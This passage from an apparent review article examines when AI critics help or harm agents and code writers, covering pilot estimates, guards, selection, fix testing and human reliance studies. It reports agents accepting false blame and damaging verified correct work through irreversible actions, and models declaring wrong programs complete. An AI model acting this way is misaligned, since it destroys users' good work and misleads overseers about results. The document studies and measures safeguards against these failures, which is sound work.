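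With written answers, a team can do much of this with little effort by saving every first answer next to its revision. Chen and colleagues recorded one set of runs in which models always revised their answers, then used it to calculate what would have happened if the system had accepted none or only some of the revisions. They required at least 60 right and 60 wrong first answers for each test to avoid estimating a rate from only a few cases.

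Such records can also be used to calculate the most a filter could achieve. On the yes-or-no questions Zhang used, accepting every revision lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 1.1 points, while accepting only the revisions that corrected a wrong answer would have raised it by 3.7 points. A filter based on the model's own confidence would capture only part of that gain because, as Hu argued, it can identify harmful revisions only as well as that confidence distinguishes right first answers from wrong ones.

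### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the failure, repair and breakage rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on a critic that interrupts an agent. They advise going ahead only if the failure rate is comfortably above the break-even rate.

A pilot used Qwen on 50 of the simulated household chores. Without the critic, the agent failed 89% of the time. The critic's repair rate was about 12% and its breakage rate about 56%, so adding it would help only if the agent's failure rate was above 82%. The pilot therefore predicted a gain, and success rose in the full test.

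The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but they fit 50 tasks run three times each. If so, 16 of the 150 runs would have succeeded without the critic, and the critic broke nine of them. It also repaired 16 of the other 134 runs, which would have failed. The 56% therefore seems to rest on 16 runs, which could have come from as few as six tasks.

With nine breakages in 16 runs, the true breakage rate could plausibly be from 30% to 80%. That range alone puts the break-even rate between 71% and 87%. A repair rate of 7% is also consistent with the counts, and would make the break-even rate 89%, the same as the agent's failure rate. Even if all 150 runs were independent, a split of 16 repairs to nine breakages could easily arise by chance if repairs and breakages were equally likely (p = 0.23).

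The pilot correctly showed that undoing the agent's last action would raise success, but it overestimated the gain, which was 4.7 points in the pilot and only 1.1 to 2.1 points in the full test. Adding a warning worked better in the full test.

Rates from one set of tasks may not apply to another. The paper also gives repair and breakage rates for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, which imply break-even failure rates of 37% for GLM and 56% for Qwen. On GAIA alone, the two agents failed 66% and 81% of the time, both above break-even, so the rule predicts gains for both. But every version of the critic lowered both agents' scores, though the losses were small enough to be due to chance.

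A small pilot is still worth running because it can catch a large drop in accuracy. MiniMax lost about 30 successes and gained four per 100 HotPotQA tasks. In a 50-task pilot, that would mean roughly 15 successes lost and two gained, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 400 trials. A team that runs 50 tasks and sees no clear loss can rule out a drop as large as MiniMax's, but not a loss of a few points.

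### Checks that keep running

A critic can become harmful after it passes its trial. If a better model replaces the writer, the failure rate may fall below the break-even rate even though the critic hasn't changed. Two ongoing checks can catch this.

One safeguard is to mix known-correct items into the critic's ordinary work and count how many it flags and how many end up wrong. If all 150 such items stay correct, the critic probably breaks fewer than 2% of right answers. When the writer is right 95% of the time and the critic repairs 45% of the wrong answers, the critic does net harm only if it breaks more than 2.4% of the right ones. A clean result on 150 items would therefore be reassuring, and it takes far fewer items than a 1,140-task trial. But the 2.4% threshold depends on good estimates of the writer's accuracy and the critic's repair rate, which known-correct items can't provide.

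The number of false alarms matters even if few of them do damage. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model reviewing its own work raised 18 false alarms about correct answers. It kept the correct answer in 15 cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. Few answers were lost because the writer ignored its critic, so a writer that followed its critic more often could have lost far more.

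The items also have to be correct. Farrag found 64 cases in which a reviewer's fix and a supposedly correct program gave different outputs for an input that the written requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of those cases and the original program in two. A team should therefore investigate an apparent false alarm before counting it against the critic. The team should also run the critic on each item more than once. Farrag happened to get a second verdict on 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and 28 of them became acceptances.

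The other ongoing check is to let a random share of real cases skip the critic, then compare their outcomes with those of the cases it reviewed. This works even for tasks that can't be run twice, such as an agent sending a payment. It also measures what happens in real use, including faults that only appear weeks later.

The two groups contain different tasks, so comparing them is much noisier than a paired trial. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 cases in each group, or about 20,000 cases in total if only one in ten skipped the critic. This check therefore suits busy systems, and smaller teams will get more from known-correct items and saved first answers.

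### Keeping a version that works

Measuring a critic's effect can reveal harm but not prevent it. One way to limit the harm is to make it easy for the recipient of a critique to leave the work unchanged. Gao and colleagues reviewed the 19 cases in which their smaller model had broken a correct program and the 69 in which their larger one had, and calculated how many each safeguard would have prevented.

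Discarding outdated test reports would have prevented 12 of the 19 breakages in one set and 34 of the 69 in the other. Adding an explicit "keep" option would have prevented only a few more. Testing every new version and restoring the last one that passed was the most effective single safeguard, preventing all 19 and 67 of the 69.

A calculation from old runs can't show how a model would behave with the safeguard on, so Gao and colleagues also ran a live trial. The smaller model had up to three steps to work on each program, and half the programs were correct at the start. In the guarded version, a change took effect only if the new program passed a separate set of tests. Otherwise the system kept the last good version.

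| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Faulty programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Declared complete and correct | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Declared complete but wrong | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |

Gao and colleagues set two conditions for success in advance. The guard had to reduce the number of wrong programs declared complete, and it could lower the share of correct programs declared complete by no more than five percentage points. The guard met neither condition. Wrong completions were too rare for the trial to show an improvement, and although the estimated loss in correct completions was three points, the true loss could have been as large as 8.5.

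At the rates in the table, the guard still leaves more programs working than having no guard, as long as fewer than about 65% are faulty to begin with. The case for it is strongest when the writer is good, which is also when a critic is most likely to do harm. But the 65% figure is very uncertain because the breakages the guard prevented all came from three tasks.

How well a guard works also depends on its tests. When Gao and colleagues tried a fuller version of the guard on 24 bugs from real projects, agents running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed nine patches with the guard on, and six were wrong. With it off, they completed three, all correct. There were too few completions to show that the guard made things worse, but its tests clearly failed to catch some faulty patches.

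Stricter checks can reject too much good work. In another analysis of recorded revisions, Gao and colleagues compared rules for deciding when a program was finished. When the model decided for itself, 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests the model could see, this fell to 2.4%, and the share of all attempts that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%. The strictest rule also required approval from a larger model and up-to-date test results. It accepted no wrong programs, but only 38.4% of attempts were accepted.

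### Choosing between finished attempts

A system can let an agent finish a task twice and use a critic to choose the better result, instead of interrupting the agent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this when the breakage rate is higher than the repair rate.

Selection has a useful property that revision lacks. The choice matters only for tasks on which one attempt succeeds and the other fails. If those make up a share m of all tasks, and the critic picks the successful attempt with probability s, then compared with a single attempt:

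change in accuracy = m × (s − ½)

The critic helps whenever it chooses correctly more than half the time, whether the writer fails on 5% of tasks or 60%. A better writer leaves less to gain from selection, but it doesn't make the same critic harmful.

The hard part is choosing the right attempt. A critic that always did so would have raised success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 points. With GLM, the real critic chose correctly on seven of the 11 tasks where the attempts differed, for a gain of 1.5 points. With Qwen, it chose correctly on two of eight, for a loss of 2.6 points. With so few tasks, it is unclear whether the critic did better than guessing. The earlier results from Agrawal and colleagues are more encouraging, because a checker stronger than the writer chose better than a majority vote.

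Selection requires at least one extra attempt, so it doesn't suit tasks where each attempt has real consequences. The rule for when to prefer it is also too simple. In the 50-task pilot, the agent failed so often that repairs outnumbered breakages, but the rule would have ruled out the critic because the breakage rate was almost five times the repair rate.

### Testing the reviewer's own fix

If a code reviewer proposes a fix when it rejects a program, the system can test that fix. Jin and Chen used such tests to catch false alarms. After a rejection, their filter runs both the original program and the proposed fix on existing tests and on new inputs written by GPT-4o.

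| Original | Reviewer's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix changes nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix would break it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Lets the reviewer judge again, up to twice |

With this filter, five models rejected fewer correct programs. Their average rejection rate for these programs fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The filter also let a few more bugs through. GPT-4o, for example, accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs without the filter and 1.8% with it.

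Farrag retested the filter with newer reviewers and working tests. The filter removed 62 of 195 false rejections, about a third. In 39 of those cases the fix behaved like the original, and in the other 23 it failed where the original worked. The share of correct programs rejected fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

The filter looks weaker here partly because many of the "false" rejections it left in place were correct. After Farrag excluded programs with known defects, the filter removed 30 of 58 false rejections. It worked about as well with only the examples printed in the requirement as with the benchmark's hidden tests, so a team may not need an extensive test suite to use it.

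At the rates Farrag measured, the filter reduces wrong verdicts overall as long as fewer than about 90% of programs are buggy. For someone who considers a missed bug ten times as bad as a false alarm, it helps only if fewer than about half are buggy. The filter works only on code that the system can run, and it has no obvious equivalent for an essay or a diagnosis.

### Requiring evidence before a change

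When a complaint can't be tested, a system can require evidence for it before letting an agent act. Mao and colleagues tried three versions of this requirement with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, whose correct work had been falsely blamed for a later problem.

The first safeguard was a written rule that the agent must find new evidence in its workspace that it can check independently before it reverses verified work. The second was a software gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user reconfirmed the action. The third used the same gate only when the recent transcript suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or overlooking evidence.

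| Safeguard | Damaged the work | Accepted at least some blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Written rule | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The triggered gate cut the damage by 74%, but the written rule, which is much easier to add, cut the share of damaged runs by 69%. Agents accepted blame more often with the gate on irreversible actions than with the written rule, but they did slightly less damage because the software stopped some of them from acting on that blame.

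Because every accusation was false, these results don't measure the harm of blocking justified corrections. If a provider had really revoked a security certificate, but the proof was on a dashboard the agent couldn't open, the written rule would leave the revoked certificate in place.

The triggered gate reduced the breakage rate by 31 percentage points, but measuring how much it lowers the repair rate would require repeating the test with some true accusations. If half of all accusations were true and both kinds of error were equally bad, the gate would be worth using as long as it lowered the repair rate by less than 31 points.

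A system may not need to block an agent if it can give the agent the right information. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a system that recomputes the numbers in papers written by an agent. In a test with 138 planted errors, none remained whether the system reported the recomputed values after an edit or refused bad edits. But refusing edits took more than twice as many turns because the agent had to keep trying.

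The same study used a fake gate as a control. It refused edits at random, as often as the real gate did, and gave only a generic message. Comparing an agent's results under the two gates shows whether the check itself helps or the agent just becomes more careful when blocked. The same method would work for a critic that interrupts an agent.

### Asking people to think first

If doctors record their own diagnoses before they see the AI's, a hospital can count how often they then change a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and how often they do the reverse. It can do this during ordinary work, as long as it eventually learns the right diagnosis.

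There is less evidence that deciding first makes people more accurate. It showed no advantage in the comparison by Everett and colleagues, where clinicians who gave their own opinion first reached 82% accuracy and those who saw the AI's first reached 85%. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, physicians decided first and rarely gave up a right answer, but no group saw the suggestions before deciding, so the order may not be the reason.

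Buçinca and colleagues found that making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues then compared two such prompts in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

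People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people prompted to consider what might change missed the most. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed clearly from people given no prompt. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong if it means an improvement over giving no prompt.

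A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high for people who looked for assumptions as for people who had no prompt (p = 0.002). But it ranked all four groups in exactly the reverse order, and it found that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, although the raw scores show they did worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong judgements as right and right ones as wrong. If so, it is evidence that looking for assumptions helps, but someone would need to check the data to be sure.

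Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the prompts worked. They rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, even though the people who used it missed the most errors.
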